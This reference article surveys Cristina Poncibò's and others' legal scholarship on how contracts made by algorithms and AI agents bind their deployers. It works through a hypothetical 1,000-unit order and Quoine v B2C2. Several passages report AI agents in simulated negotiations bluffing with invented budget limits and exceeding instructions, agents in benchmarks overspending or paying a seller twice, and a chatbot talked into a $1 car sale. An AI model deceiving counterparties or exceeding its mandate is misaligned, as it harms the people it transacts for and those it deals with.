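# Cristina Poncibò on contracts made by algorithms and autonomous AI systems

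## Poncibò's work and the kinds of automated contract

Automated contracting is the use of software to make or perform agreements. The simplest programs carry out terms that people have already agreed, as when a bank's system pays a standing order each month. More advanced software also picks the price, the quantity or the other party, and makes the deal before any person has looked at it. Cristina Poncibò, Professor of Comparative Private Law at the University of Turin, studies whom a deal legally binds, and to what, when no human chose its terms.

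The question is awkward for contract law, whose rules depend on what people intended, said and understood. The European Commission's High-Level Forum on Justice for Growth discussed the subject in October 2025, and the Commission sees the difficulty as applying "human-centric contract laws" to dealings with, or between, AI systems. Poncibò approaches the question as a comparative lawyer, someone who studies how different legal systems handle the same problem. She has a doctorate in comparative law from Florence and a Cambridge master's degree in AI ethics and society, according to her ITC-ILO profile. On her University of Turin page, she places her research where law meets science and technology.

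### The texts and who wrote them

Poncibò's writing on automated contracts began with blockchain code and reached AI some years later. In *Quandary of Smart Contracts and Remedies* (2018), she and Larry DiMatteo, a professor of contract law at the University of Florida, asked whether courts still have a role when a contract enforces itself, and concluded that contract law remains the default. A note on the first page credits DiMatteo with parts 1 and 2 and Poncibò with parts 3 and 4. This division matters to anyone citing the article for her views on AI, because all the passages on AI, including a call for new regulation, are in DiMatteo's parts. Hers cover smart contracts on a blockchain and the protections that parties can build into them. The article's page footer gives the year as 2019, but the printed contents of the European Review of Private Law (2018) list it in the sixth issue of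 2018.

Several contributors to that issue, including Riccardo de Caria and Eric Tjong Tjin Tai, wrote on the same topics a year later in *The Cambridge Handbook of Smart Contracts, Blockchain Technology and Digital Platforms* (2019), which DiMatteo, Michel Cannarsa and Poncibò edited. The three editors wrote the opening chapter together. The printed contents credit Chapter 7, on contractual and noncontractual remedies, jointly to Poncibò and DiMatteo. Cambridge's web page for the chapter lists the three editors instead of the two authors, so a citation copied from it wrongly adds Cannarsa, who wrote the chapter on interpretation. Georgetown Law also lists Poncibò's own 2020 book on comparative law and the blockchain.

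Poncibò's own work first addresses AI in 2022, when she extended the subject of remedies to it in *Remedies for Artificial Intelligence* (Poncibò, 2022), a chapter she wrote alone for a volume she edited with Martin Ebers and Mimi Zou. *Artificial Intelligence as a Communication Tool in Contract Law* (Poncibò, 2023), also written alone, bears most directly on the question of who is bound. In it, she treats the AI system as a means of communicating a party's consent and asks whether the system's declarations can create obligations.

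Her 2024 chapter on consumers covers AI-powered platforms and the EU rules that apply to them. It appeared in *The Cambridge Handbook of AI and Consumer Law*, which she edited with DiMatteo and Geraint Howells. Cambridge's web page for the chapter again lists the editors as its authors, but the printed contents list only Poncibò. Christian Twigg-Flesner wrote the chapter on "digital delegates", which is the closest in the book to the problem of software that buys on someone's behalf. As an editor, Poncibò does not necessarily share his views.

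### Offer, acceptance and intent to be bound

In the ordinary account, a contract forms when one side makes an offer and the other accepts it. An offer is a proposal complete enough that a plain yes turns it into an agreement. A reply that changes the price or quantity is a new offer, which needs its own acceptance. English law usually treats a listed price as an invitation to make an offer, so in a typical online sale the buyer's order is the offer and the seller's confirmation is the acceptance.

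Both sides must also intend the exchange to be legally binding, as they do in a sale but not in a promise to come to dinner. Courts cannot observe intent directly, so they give great weight to what a party's words and conduct would have conveyed to a reasonable person on the other side. A trader who signs an order form without reading it therefore has a contract, whatever he was thinking. Intent to be bound, in this sense, covers both a party's actual intent and the intent the other side could reasonably infer.

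This account is hard to apply to software because when a program sends an order, a human may not have thought about that order at all, only decided earlier to switch the program on. In *Smart Contracts and Contract Law* (2019), the opening chapter of their handbook, DiMatteo, Cannarsa and Poncibò therefore identify consent and the intention to be legally bound as the points that automation puts in doubt. The program can't be the party either, because a party needs legal capacity, the standing to hold rights and owe debts, and no major legal system gives software that standing. Somebody else has to answer for the order, most obviously the deployer, meaning the person or firm that uses the system to make or perform contracts. Lawyers use the term attribution for treating a system's output as the act of a particular person.

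Contract rules differ between common law and civil law systems. Common law, used in England, the United States and Australia, grew largely out of judges' decisions, while civil law, used in Italy, France and Germany, rests on comprehensive codes. A common law contract generally needs consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in exchange; civil law systems do not require this. DiMatteo and colleagues point out that the common law also does not recognise hardship, a doctrine that allows relief when later events upset the balance of a contract, and that England and Wales do not accept a general duty of good faith. They therefore expect civil law courts to be readier to make a party hand back gains from a contract that was carried out automatically. American law, however, does impose a duty of good faith in carrying out a contract.

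### Four kinds of contract

Writers on the subject use several overlapping labels. The useful question about each is how much a person has decided before the software takes over.

A smart contract is an agreement, or part of one, written as code that carries itself out. It usually runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep in identical copies under no central authority. The programmer Nick Szabo coined the term in the 1990s, and "smart" refers only to the self-performance. People settle nearly everything by choosing the terms and writing them as if-then rules. The program checks whether a condition holds and then acts, with no discretion, and by default nobody can change the code once it is running. For instance, code might hold a buyer's money and release it once a carrier reports delivery. The program cannot detect the delivery itself, so it depends on an oracle, a trusted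 source that writes outside facts onto the blockchain.

Whether such code is legally a contract depends on the deal. For a simple payment on delivery, DiMatteo and colleagues accept that the code can be equivalent to a written contract. In a larger transaction, they see it as one function of an agreement that otherwise exists in words. Legislators have sometimes left the question open. DiMatteo notes in his half of the 2018 article that Nevada approved blockchain in 2017 as a means of making contracts, but did not expressly declare that smart contracts are contracts.

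The term "algorithmic contract" comes from the American legal scholar Lauren Henry Scholz, who defines it in *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017) as a contract in which an algorithm determines a party's obligations. She distinguishes two roles that the algorithm may play. As a negotiator, it chooses which terms to offer or accept before the agreement exists. In high-speed securities trading, for example, people decide to trade and set the program's objective, and the program decides when to trade and at what price. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell 9% with no market or political event to explain it. Scholz points out that each trade that afternoon was also a contract, at a price that an algorithm had set.

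With a gap-filler, the parties agree the deal themselves but leave a term blank, and agree that an algorithm will supply it later. Scholz finds this fairly easy to fit into existing law, since merchants have long agreed to pay "the market price" on some future date, but she worries that parties may leave gaps that are too wide.

She draws two more distinctions that later arguments depend on. The first is between mere tools, which are no different in law from a calculator or a basic spreadsheet, and what she calls artificial agents. A firm has entrusted these agents with a goal, and they use details that the firm never sees. The second distinction divides artificial agents into clear boxes, whose logic a person can follow, and black boxes, whose logic is in practice opaque. The black-box negotiator is her hard case, since it can arrive at terms that its own developer could not have predicted.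 A smart contract may or may not be algorithmic, because "smart" describes how an agreement is performed and "algorithmic" describes how its terms came about.

The self-driving contract, which Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett proposed in 2017, takes gap-filling much further. Under their three-part definition, which DiMatteo sets out in his half of the 2018 article, the parties fix only broad objectives at the start, AI and data analysis translate those objectives into a specific term or directive at the time of performance, and the translation is based on information that arrived after the parties signed. For example, a manufacturer and its supplier might agree only to keep the factory stocked at the lowest joint cost and to split the savings, and the software would then set each week's quantity and price. Unlike a smart contract, this contract does not enforce itself, and a party that ignores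 a directive is in breach.

DiMatteo wrote in 2018 that no self-driving contract existed and that AI able to do the translating might be some time away. But Casey and Niblett (2024) returned to the idea in *Self-Driving Contracts and AI*, subtitled "Present and Near Future".

The fourth kind is the contract made by an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions, such as placing an order, without a person approving each step. The user states a goal and perhaps some limits. The agent may then choose the seller, timing, quantity and price, and click through the seller's standard terms. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that Mastercard and Visa have released platforms that let AI agents pay for things on consumers' behalf, and observes that users often neither know nor approve the terms. In Scholz's scheme, such an agent is a negotiator and often a black box.

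The word "agent" can mislead here, because in law an agent is someone with authority to act for another person, the principal, and to make contracts in the principal's name. AI agents so far lack that legal status, and whether courts should treat them by analogy is disputed. Nilesh Patel, a lawyer at the American firm FBT Gibbons, points out that with AI agents the signs of human assent are now scattered across settings, permissions and individual transactions. Patel adds that even when identity and authority are clear, this raises questions about which terms govern, what counts as acceptance, when the contract is formed, and how much the agent's own discretion affects assent.

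### An order for 1,000 units

The following example was invented for this reference. A firm tells its AI agent to buy about 100 units of a component at up to €50 each. The agent orders 1,000 units at €48 each from a seller's automated system. The seller's records show that this buyer always orders between 80 and 120 units, but the system confirms the order. Nobody at either firm sees the order before the system confirms it, and nobody yet knows why the agent chose 1,000.

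The price is within the buyer's limit, but the quantity is ten times what the buyer asked for, and the bill is €48,000 when the buyer expected to spend around €5,000 at most. The seller never saw the instruction to the agent, but it had the order history, and a clerk looking at that history might well have phoned to check.

If this is a contract at all, it is one made by an AI agent. It is also an algorithmic contract, since software set the quantity and the price. It is not self-driving, because the terms were complete when the order went in. It would also be a smart contract only if code then carried out the deal automatically, for instance by releasing the €48,000 as soon as the goods left the warehouse.

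## Consent and attribution when an AI system makes the agreement

The buyer in the 1,000-unit example could argue that it owes the seller nothing:

1. A contract binds a party only if that party intended to be bound by it.
2. Nobody at the buyer's firm foresaw this deal, so the firm did not intend it.
3. The AI system has no will that the law recognises, so it cannot supply the missing intent.
4. Therefore there is no contract.

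Tom Allen and Robin Widdison considered a version of this argument in 1996. They imagined a seller's computer that checks the stock, calculates a price, accepts an order and charges the buyer without the seller's knowledge. According to Drazdauskas (2024), in *Intention to be Bound when Forming Contracts by Automated Means*, they doubted that the ordinary rules could cover this case, because the seller would have to intend contracts whose content and timing it did not know. They thought this would stretch the idea of intent until it meant nothing.

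Drazdauskas calls views that detach the system's acts from its user "separation" theories, and contrasts them with "attribution" theories, which treat those acts as the user's own. Legislators have largely chosen attribution, as has UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law. He found no court that had serious difficulty with it. Most scholars also reject the buyer's conclusion, but they disagree about which premise is wrong, and this affects who wins when a system does something its deployer never wanted.

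### Poncibò on expressing consent through AI

In Poncibò's 2023 article, AI systems are communication tools that "externalize" a party's consent, putting it into a form the other side can see and act on. If that is right, the third premise does not help the buyer, because people make contracts by telephone every day and a telephone has no will either. The second premise also becomes doubtful, because the consent belongs to the person behind the system.

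She then asks how this works for the basic elements of a contract (the parties, subject, price and acceptance). Someone who writes a letter has normally settled them all. In the 1,000-unit order, the buyer chose the component and set a price ceiling, but software chose the quantity and exact price, and other software accepted. The agent therefore expressed a consent that no person had fully formed. The article's abstract gives no clear answer on whether such a declaration can create obligations.

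Poncibò concludes that relying on AI to make agreements seriously challenges contract theory but may also be an opportunity. Consent as "a mere formality and procedural practice" could give way to "new models of consent". Clicking "I agree" under terms that few people read is a familiar example of the formality.

The abstract does not specify which new models Poncibò has in mind, and the phrase could cover very different rules. A deployer might consent in advance to a defined range of deals, or a person might have to approve any unusual order. The law could also let the deployer back out afterwards, and Bravo (2024), in *Intelligenza artificiale, autonomia contrattuale e meccanismi di controllo*, proposes a general right of withdrawal from contracts made through AI systems. These rules would treat the 1,000-unit order differently.

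Others had criticised the communication-tool view before she wrote. Dahiyat (2020), in *Law and software agents*, accepts that it fits electronic data interchange (EDI), in which the computers of established trading partners exchange standard messages under a prior agreement. An EDI system might send a purchase order whenever stock falls below a set level. If the order is wrong, the cause is usually human error in the programming or settings. But Dahiyat thinks the view fails for software that changes its own instructions, because an unwanted order may then involve no human error and no fault in transmission. Browne Jacobson's *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* makes the same distinction between EDI and AI agents.

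Dahiyat also finds the view too harsh on users, who would bear every loss, however unforeseeable. Its defenders reply that this gives users a reason to choose and monitor their systems carefully. Deciding who should bear the losses doesn't settle whether anyone consented. His point about autonomy is more serious for Poncibò, since a theory of how consent is communicated doesn't explain who formed it. Her call for new models may be a response to this gap. In Germany, at least, *From Code to Consent* describes the tool view as still the prevailing opinion, so a purchaser must stand by what its AI system declares.

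### The objective test of intent

The first premise leaves open whether the intent must be actual or only apparent. Common law courts mostly look for apparent intent, using what lawyers call the objective test. In the standard American case, *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia farmer signed a sale of his land over drinks and later said he had been bluffing, but the court enforced the sale. Hoffman, in *Agentic...Zombies?*, points out that the test requires both that a reasonable person would have understood the words as an agreement and that the other party actually did.

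Eliza Mik relies on this test to deny that AI raises a special problem of intent. Mik (2023), in *Much ado about artificial intelligence*, argues that the common law generally disregards how a party's statement came about. If a firm could disown what appears on a screen because a mindless program produced it, nobody could rely on anything they read there. Mik (2025), in *Artificial intention, unintended contracts*, adds that the program's complexity makes no difference because the output matters, "not the computation itself". She sees no need to give software an intention of its own, let alone legal personhood.

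Mik's argument is about the common law, but Herbosch (2023), in *Contracting with Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar result by comparing several legal systems. He takes the buyer's argument seriously and agrees that it is hard to see a "meeting of the minds" when one side may not even know that a contract is being made. But he finds that the law often applies the intent requirement loosely and that lawyers state it too generally. He concludes that intent is no obstacle to contracts made through AI once lawyers describe its role more precisely. Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, likewise sees no need for a special regime, even for unexpected outputs. Herbosch's finding counters the claim that no such contract can exist, but it is less help in deciding whether a particular strange order binds the firm that sent it, because even a loose requirement has some limit.

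Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, challenges the objective test itself. He imagines two language models, representing nobody's interests, exchanging an offer of 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and an acceptance. This looks like a deal, so if appearance were all that mattered, courts would have to enforce it, which Toomey considers absurd. He concludes that the objective test is a rule of evidence, and that courts look at outward signs because they want to find real agreements and do not trust what people later say they intended.

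Hoffman largely accepts this theory but doubts that it will decide many cases, because real systems have deployers, and the firms dealing with these systems rely on what the systems do. He also cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. According to the official comment, the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine".

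Toomey's example shows that the objective test needs some human conduct to start from. It does not help the buyer of the 1,000 units, because that buyer wanted components and switched on an agent to get them. In automated contracting, the human conduct is usually the decision to deploy the system, so a good deal depends on how much a firm agrees to by deploying it.

### How far advance consent stretches

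In earlier work that Drazdauskas summarises, Mik argues that a person who sets up a computer to make contracts intends in advance to make them without knowing about each one, since that is the purpose of automating. The law has never required both sides to agree at the same moment, and people often learn of their contracts late, as when an acceptance sits unread in a letterbox. The owner of a vending machine does not know about each sale, and Drazdauskas adds that a bus company does not know about each passenger who boards and stamps a ticket.

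These examples show that a party need not know when a contract forms, but they are weaker evidence that it need not know the terms. The vending machine's owner chose the drinks and set the prices, and the bus company set the fare. High-frequency trading, another of Mik's examples, is closer to the problem because the program also picks the price.

Scholz argues that the objective test requires an apparent intention to be bound by particular terms, not just a general wish to make a contract. If a firm tells a black-box algorithm to do something whenever it serves the firm's interests, the firm has arguably promised nothing definite. She therefore thinks that contracts made by black-box negotiators are probably unenforceable under existing American law. She also doubts that there is consideration when algorithms negotiate on both sides, because modern law requires a bargain between the parties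 and only the software has bargained.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reach the opposite conclusion about the same kind of instruction. A principal who gives a human agent a broad mandate, such as to negotiate the best available terms, bears the risk of how the agent uses it. They see no reason to treat software differently, particularly because deployers often understand their systems better than the other side does.

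Gervais and Nay also tested how far AI agents go beyond their instructions. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, one agent had to minimise cost, keep flexibility and obtain the source code, while the other had to maximise revenue, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or script. Every negotiation ended in agreement, usually in under half the permitted rounds, and the agents produced terms that their instructions had not mentioned. They also bluffed by inventing budget ceilings and cost constraints. Gervais and Nay argue that such surprises strengthen the case for binding the principal, because the principal chose to delegate the discretion. The experiment shows that a deployer can't expect to foresee the terms, but whether the deployer should be bound by them is still a legal judgement.

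They have the better argument where the mandate is broad. Scholz distinguishes black-box contracts from unread standard forms because a form has fixed terms that the signer could have read, whereas nobody knows what the algorithm will agree to. That is true when the firm switches the system on. But by the time an offer reaches the other side, its terms are fixed and readable, and the objective test depends on how the offer looks to the recipient.

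But the buyer of the 1,000 units gave a narrower instruction, to buy about 100, and advance consent to buy 100 does not cover 1,000. If the order binds the buyer, it must do so under some other rule.

### The system as an agent

Agency law has rules for when an agent's agreement binds a principal. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has expressly or implicitly told it to do. It has apparent authority when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised deal by approving it afterwards. Applying these rules to software requires some justification because they were developed for people.

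Sartor (2018), in *Contracts in the Infosphere*, supplies one by rejecting the third premise. Sartor argues that a firm delegates thinking to software when it lets the software decide whether to contract, with whom and on what terms. The software is then the real author of the contract and has the beliefs, goals and intentions relevant to the contract. The rules for human agents should therefore apply in principle, with the legal effects falling on the user.

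Software does not have to be conscious for the law to attribute intentions to it. Sartor (2009), in *Cognitive automata and the law*, borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can predict a falling stone from physics and a lighter's spark from its design. With something more complex, it may work best to assume that it has beliefs and goals and will act on them. Sartor thinks this is enough for legal purposes, since judges cannot look inside human minds either and must infer a killer's intention from evidence such as the purchase of a gun. If judges could not make the same inference about software, he argues, the law would have to drop mental concepts altogether or keep a second set of rules for machines.

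One part of agency law, however, works poorly for software. A human agent who claims authority that he does not have must usually compensate the outsider who relied on him, but software has no money of its own. If the principal escapes the contract because the system exceeded its authority, the other side may have nobody to sue. Sartor's argument for attributing intentions to software does not solve this problem. Bravo thinks the rules on representation cannot be adapted to AI systems at all.

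Scholz avoids the debate about minds by calling the algorithm a "constructive" agent, which the law treats as an agent only for forming contracts. This would let courts enforce many of the black-box contracts that she considers doubtful under existing law. The company can authorise the algorithm beforehand, but she expects ratification to be more common, since few companies could specify every decision in advance. She suggests that a company could show it meant to be bound by running a second program that reports on the first in real time, insuring against the algorithm's unexpected behaviour, or having a human approve each transaction.

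Poncibò's reliance on ratification is a weak point. Ratification requires evidence that the company knew of the deal and chose to accept it, so a company could wait to see whether the price moved in its favour before deciding. Requiring human approval would prevent this but lose much of the benefit of automation. Insurance is evidence only that the company expected surprises.

Scholz's main example does not fit her theory well. The DAO was an investment fund run by code on a blockchain, and in 2016 someone exploited a weakness in the code to take $50 million from it. She argues that the code could bind the investors as their agent, so they should not get the money back. But the investors had not ratified the withdrawal. They had only invested in a system whose behaviour they could not predict, which is the kind of general consent that she elsewhere finds too vague.

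### Attribution without legal personality

Sartor, Scholz, and Gervais and Nay all treat software as a kind of agent without making it a legal person with its own rights and debts. A court can therefore hold the deployer to the order without deciding the AI's legal status.

Some writers have proposed legal personality anyway. Allen and Widdison thought it might be a convenient way round the missing intent, though they did not believe that computers were conscious. In the scheme Dahiyat describes, a public registry would assess and certify each system, and the user would give it its own fund. Anyone dealing with the system could check how much the fund held, and the user could lose no more than it had paid in. This would fill the gap in Sartor's account by giving the seller someone to sue, but only up to the size of the fund. It would also let the user limit its losses by putting in very little.

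Hoffman recounts that after Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The customer claimed negligent misrepresentation, so the decision is only indirect authority on who is bound by a contract.

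### The 1,000-unit order under each account

Poncibò, Mik and Herbosch would all start from the message that the buyer's system sent. It named the goods, the price and a quantity of 1,000, and the seller's system confirmed it. On Poncibò's approach, the agent expressed the buyer's consent inaccurately, which she treats as a matter of mistake. For Mik, how the agent arrived at 1,000 is irrelevant. Herbosch's analysis rebuts the objection that nobody intended the deal. For their different reasons, all three would probably find that there is a contract on its face and that the buyer has to find a way out of it. Under the objective test, the buyer's best argument is the order history, because a reasonable seller who knew it might have read 1,000 as a slip for 100.

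Sartor, like Gervais and Nay, starts from the agent's authority. The agent may have "intended" to buy 1,000 units, but the buyer had told it to buy about 100, so it had no actual authority to place an order that large. The seller would have to show apparent authority. It could point to earlier orders the buyer had let the agent place, but none came near 1,000 units, so they give little reason to believe the agent could order that many, and the buyer would probably win.

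For Scholz, much would depend on what the buyer did next. If a manager saw the order and accepted the delivery, the buyer would have ratified it. If the manager refused it at once, the buyer would probably not be bound. The outcome is less clear if the buyer's warehouse software books in the goods and pays the invoice before anyone notices. Hoffman describes a similar case, in which a purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend on terms that its firm never saw, and on Monday the firm keeps accepting and paying for the goods. He thinks a plea of ignorance would conflict with the rule against wilful blindness.

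Small changes to the facts remove most of the disagreement. If the agent had ordered 110 units, every account would bind the buyer. If it had ordered 1,000 from a seller with no order history to check, nearly every account would still bind the buyer, because the seller would have had no reason to doubt the order. Only Scholz's emphasis on ratification might let the buyer refuse. The choice of theory matters most when an order departs from the deployer's instructions and also looks suspicious to the other side.

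In this case, however, nobody at the seller's firm had seen the order, so nobody could have been suspicious of it. This matters because the second part of the objective test depends on what the seller actually believed. On Sartor's account, a court could look to the beliefs of the seller's system. On any other account, it would have to decide whether a firm knows what is in its own records when the software that confirmed the order never checked them.

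## Mistakes and remedies

A contract that looks valid can still fail if one side made a mistake. Courts allow this sparingly, because anyone who regrets a deal can claim afterwards to have meant something else. They usually ask what the other side knew. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939, sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant per piece. The earlier negotiations had used prices per piece, as the trade normally did, so the buyer must have noticed the mistake. The court did not hold the sellers to their offer.

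Civil law systems have their own versions of this rule. Italian law lets a party annul a contract for an essential mistake that a person of normal diligence could have detected, and treats errors in declaring or transmitting a party's intention the same way. German law lets a party annul a contract for an error in its declaration even if the other side could not have noticed the error. But the mistaken party must pay for losses the other side suffered by relying on the deal, unless the other side should have known about the error.

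Poncibò's 2023 article treats mistakes in AI-made contracts as "communication gaps". The gap is between what a party meant and what the system declared, which fits her view of AI as a means of communication. She considers the contractual liability of the parties, programmers, software developers, AI systems and oracles. Any of them could cause a gap. An oracle, for example, might supply a wrong price to a system that otherwise works perfectly. Suing some of them would be of little use, because an AI system owns nothing and a programmer usually has no contract with the person who lost money.

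### Three ways to order too much

The buyer in the 1,000-unit example does not know why its agent chose that number, and the reason may matter in law. If a manager had typed 1,000 instead of 100, the system would have passed on the wrong instruction unchanged, and the mistake would be no different from a slip in a letter.

Alternatively, the seller might list the component in packs of ten, and a program that fills in the order form might enter 100 packs. The manager gave the right instruction, but a coding error garbled it, much as a telegraph office might once have done.

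The agent might also have calculated that a bulk order would reduce the price to €48 and avoid reordering. In that case, the agent worked correctly, but the order was still unwanted. The law of mistake helps least here, because the order looks more like a bad business decision than a slip.

Coding errors are harder to distinguish from unwanted choices when the software is a language model. A coding error is a departure from what the program was supposed to do, and nobody has specified what a language model should do in every case. Evidence may also be scarce. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which tests how well merchants' websites serve AI buyers, points out that the AI agent may hold the only record of the terms it saw.

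### *Quoine v B2C2*

The leading decision on mistakes in contracts made by machines is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which Poncibò's 2023 abstract does not mention. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using its own software. On 19 April 2017, the software sold ether to two other traders in 13 trades at about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate of around 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

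Six days earlier, Quoine had changed some passwords and forgotten to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program placed most of the standing orders on the platform, so the orders slowly ran out. Quoine's system then wrongly calculated that the two traders could no longer cover their loans, and it bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2's software had too few orders to calculate a price, so it used the fallback of 10 bitcoin that B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed for this situation.

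Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms said filled orders were irreversible. B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the trades were void because the two traders had been mistaken about the price. Under Singapore's common law, a mistake by one side makes a contract void only if it concerns a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of it. Singapore courts can also set a contract aside in equity, a more flexible body of rules, if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

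No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority chose that of the programmer, Boonen. Both sides' programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the best evidence of what B2C2 knew was what Boonen knew when he wrote the code. The court would also count anything he learned before the trades took place, so that a programmer could not discover an error and leave the program running to profit from it. The court asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his fallback price, and had set out to exploit this.

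The majority found that he had not. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and had lowered it twice. The majority also held that the traders were not mistaken about a term. Every algorithm had worked as programmed, and the traders had wrongly believed that the platform would not fail.

Jonathan Mance dissented. He agreed that the common law rule did not apply, but he would have let Quoine undo the trades in equity. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. He found the answer plain, because at 6.15 the next morning Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen thought afterwards, and that traders who choose to deal through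 algorithms have given up the chance to review each deal.

Mance's test gives the more sensible result on these facts. The majority's test is very hard to satisfy, because a programmer can nearly always imagine some honest reason for a strange trade. It also gives programmers little reason to think about what their fallback prices might do. But the majority's test is predictable, and Quoine could have protected itself by contract. It had posted a notice reserving the right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the notice never became part of its agreement with users.

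Quoine v B2C2 is hard to analyse by considering only the two contracting parties. B2C2's software computed its price correctly, and the traders gave no wrong instruction. The error came from the outside data that the exchange, Quoine, supplied. Poncibò's inclusion of oracles is useful here because Quoine's price-fetching program worked much like one.

The majority's reasoning is also hard to extend to AI agents. Boonen wrote the rule that produced the price, whereas the engineers who trained a language model know nothing about a particular order for components. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for a computer with "a mind of its own". Courts could instead ask what the AI system itself believed, but Oliver, a commentator cited by Gilbert + Tobin, thinks this would be difficult and expensive for them, even if possible in theory.

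The difficulty mostly disappears when one party is human. Gilbert + Tobin also describe a customer who talked a General Motors dealer's chatbot into selling him a new car for $1. He must have known the dealer did not mean it, so the ordinary rule would release the dealer.

### How often buying agents get it wrong

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), language models bargained as buyers and sellers. The buyers accepted deals above their budget in 0.36% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 11.76% with Qwen2.5-7B, the lowest and highest rates among nine models. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price. Some budgets were set below the seller's cost to test whether the agent would walk away. Gilbert + Tobin put the rate of overspending at 10%, but only Qwen2.5-7B reached that level overall. Some agents also paid more than the retail price while staying within budget, often after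 telling the seller how much they could spend.

Those models are now old, and the best current ones do better. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each failed only one of 80 payment tasks, and none of them paid wrongly or overspent. Other models were much less reliable. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks designed to trick the agent, while GPT-6 Luna passed two. When a seller asked to be paid again for data the agent had already bought, Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused every time.

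An AI agent can stay within budget and still buy something the user doesn't want. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tested sixteen models, which bought an item priced 20% above the user's stated limit only 0.4% of the time. But when told that an affordable item was a poor match for the user's taste, they still bought it 89% of the time. People disagree about whether this is wrong: 24% said the agent should not buy, 47% that it should ask first, and 29% that it should go ahead.

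AI agents still struggle with more complicated purchases. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), where agents had to fill a basket within a budget using coupons, the best set-up succeeded on 61.2% of tasks. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had agents run an online business, and all 18 models tested sent some of their purchasing budget to fraudulent suppliers. Over half of that money went on defective goods. A buyer cheated in this way can bring a claim against the supplier if it can find the supplier.

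None of these results shows how often a system orders ten times too many units. But they suggest that the best models are becoming less likely to breach a clear numerical limit, and that more of the remaining problems will be purchases that the instructions allowed but the user did not want. The law of mistake offers little relief for such purchases.

### Remedies when the code has already performed

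Smart contracts were supposed to make many of these disputes unnecessary. The theory, according to the publisher's summary of the remedies chapter in DiMatteo and colleagues' 2019 handbook, is that nobody needs a remedy for breach if code makes breach impossible.

In her half of DiMatteo and Poncibò's 2018 article, Poncibò argues that courts deal with broken promises but also undo deals that nobody should have carried out. Code cannot make an unenforceable term enforceable. If a lender's program automatically collects an illegal rate of interest, the borrower can still sue to get the money back. Poncibò expects such claims for restitution, and orders to give up profits, to become more common as breach becomes rarer.

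Poncibò's main example is an asset that changes hands through a smart contract. A court later annuls the transfer, perhaps because of fraud or duress. The asset legally belongs to the original owner, but the blockchain, which the court cannot edit, still lists the new owner. She proposes that the court order the new owner to transfer the asset back.

This works if the court can find the new owner. Poncibò acknowledges that blockchain users often act under pseudonyms and that it may be unclear which country's courts have jurisdiction. She therefore turns to protections that parties can apply themselves. She calls these "measures" to distinguish them from court remedies, and divides them into proactive and reactive measures.

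Proactive measures operate before anything goes wrong. The code can make breach technically impossible, for instance by locking up the buyer's payment at the start. It can also let a party leave the contract at a loss fixed in advance. Poncibò recognises that these measures have limits, because any code may contain bugs and programmers cannot plan for every event. She suggests that victims of bad code might sue for negligent coding or updating.

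Reactive measures are trust, reputation and what Poncibò calls social repudiation. She compares blockchain communities to the eleventh-century Maghribi traders, who excluded cheats from their trading network. She concedes that the comparison fails where a cheat can return under a new pseudonym. One answer is to tie each pseudonym to a real person or business. That would restore the value of a reputation, but it would also make the person easier to sue, which removes part of the reason for avoiding the courts.

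Social repudiation means that the community rejects a result. Poncibò's example is the 2016 theft from the DAO, a blockchain investment fund. In her view, the theft was not a breach, because the hacker followed the fund's rules, though maliciously. Users of Ethereum, the blockchain on which the fund ran, reversed the theft through a hard fork, a change to the shared software. The fork broke the principle that nobody rewrites the record. Some users rejected the change and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

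The DAO shows that a blockchain community can correct a disaster if enough of its members care. A firm with 900 unwanted components could not expect thousands of strangers to change their software for it. Poncibò says that hard forks are not readily available as a remedy. She also mentions a public authority with the power to alter the blockchain after fraud or mistake. This would help in smaller cases, but users would have to trust the authority, and many chose a blockchain to avoid that.

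Poncibò concludes that self-help measures may reduce the use of courts but cannot replace them, and that rules such as mistake, duress and good faith still apply to code. This is convincing for smart contracts, and *Quoine* supports it in one respect, because the parties spent years in court even though the trades had settled automatically. B2C2 won, but the trial judge refused to order Quoine to return the bitcoin because its price had risen so much, and left B2C2 to claim damages.

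### Measures for systems that nobody can predict

Poncibò designed this scheme for code that executes exactly as written. The catalogue abstract of her 2022 chapter on AI describes only the book as a whole, so it does not show whether she changed the scheme. *AI and Contract Performance* (2022), a chapter in another handbook that she co-edited, starts from the problem that nobody can reliably predict what an AI system will do, and considers whether the operator is liable in contract when the system malfunctions.

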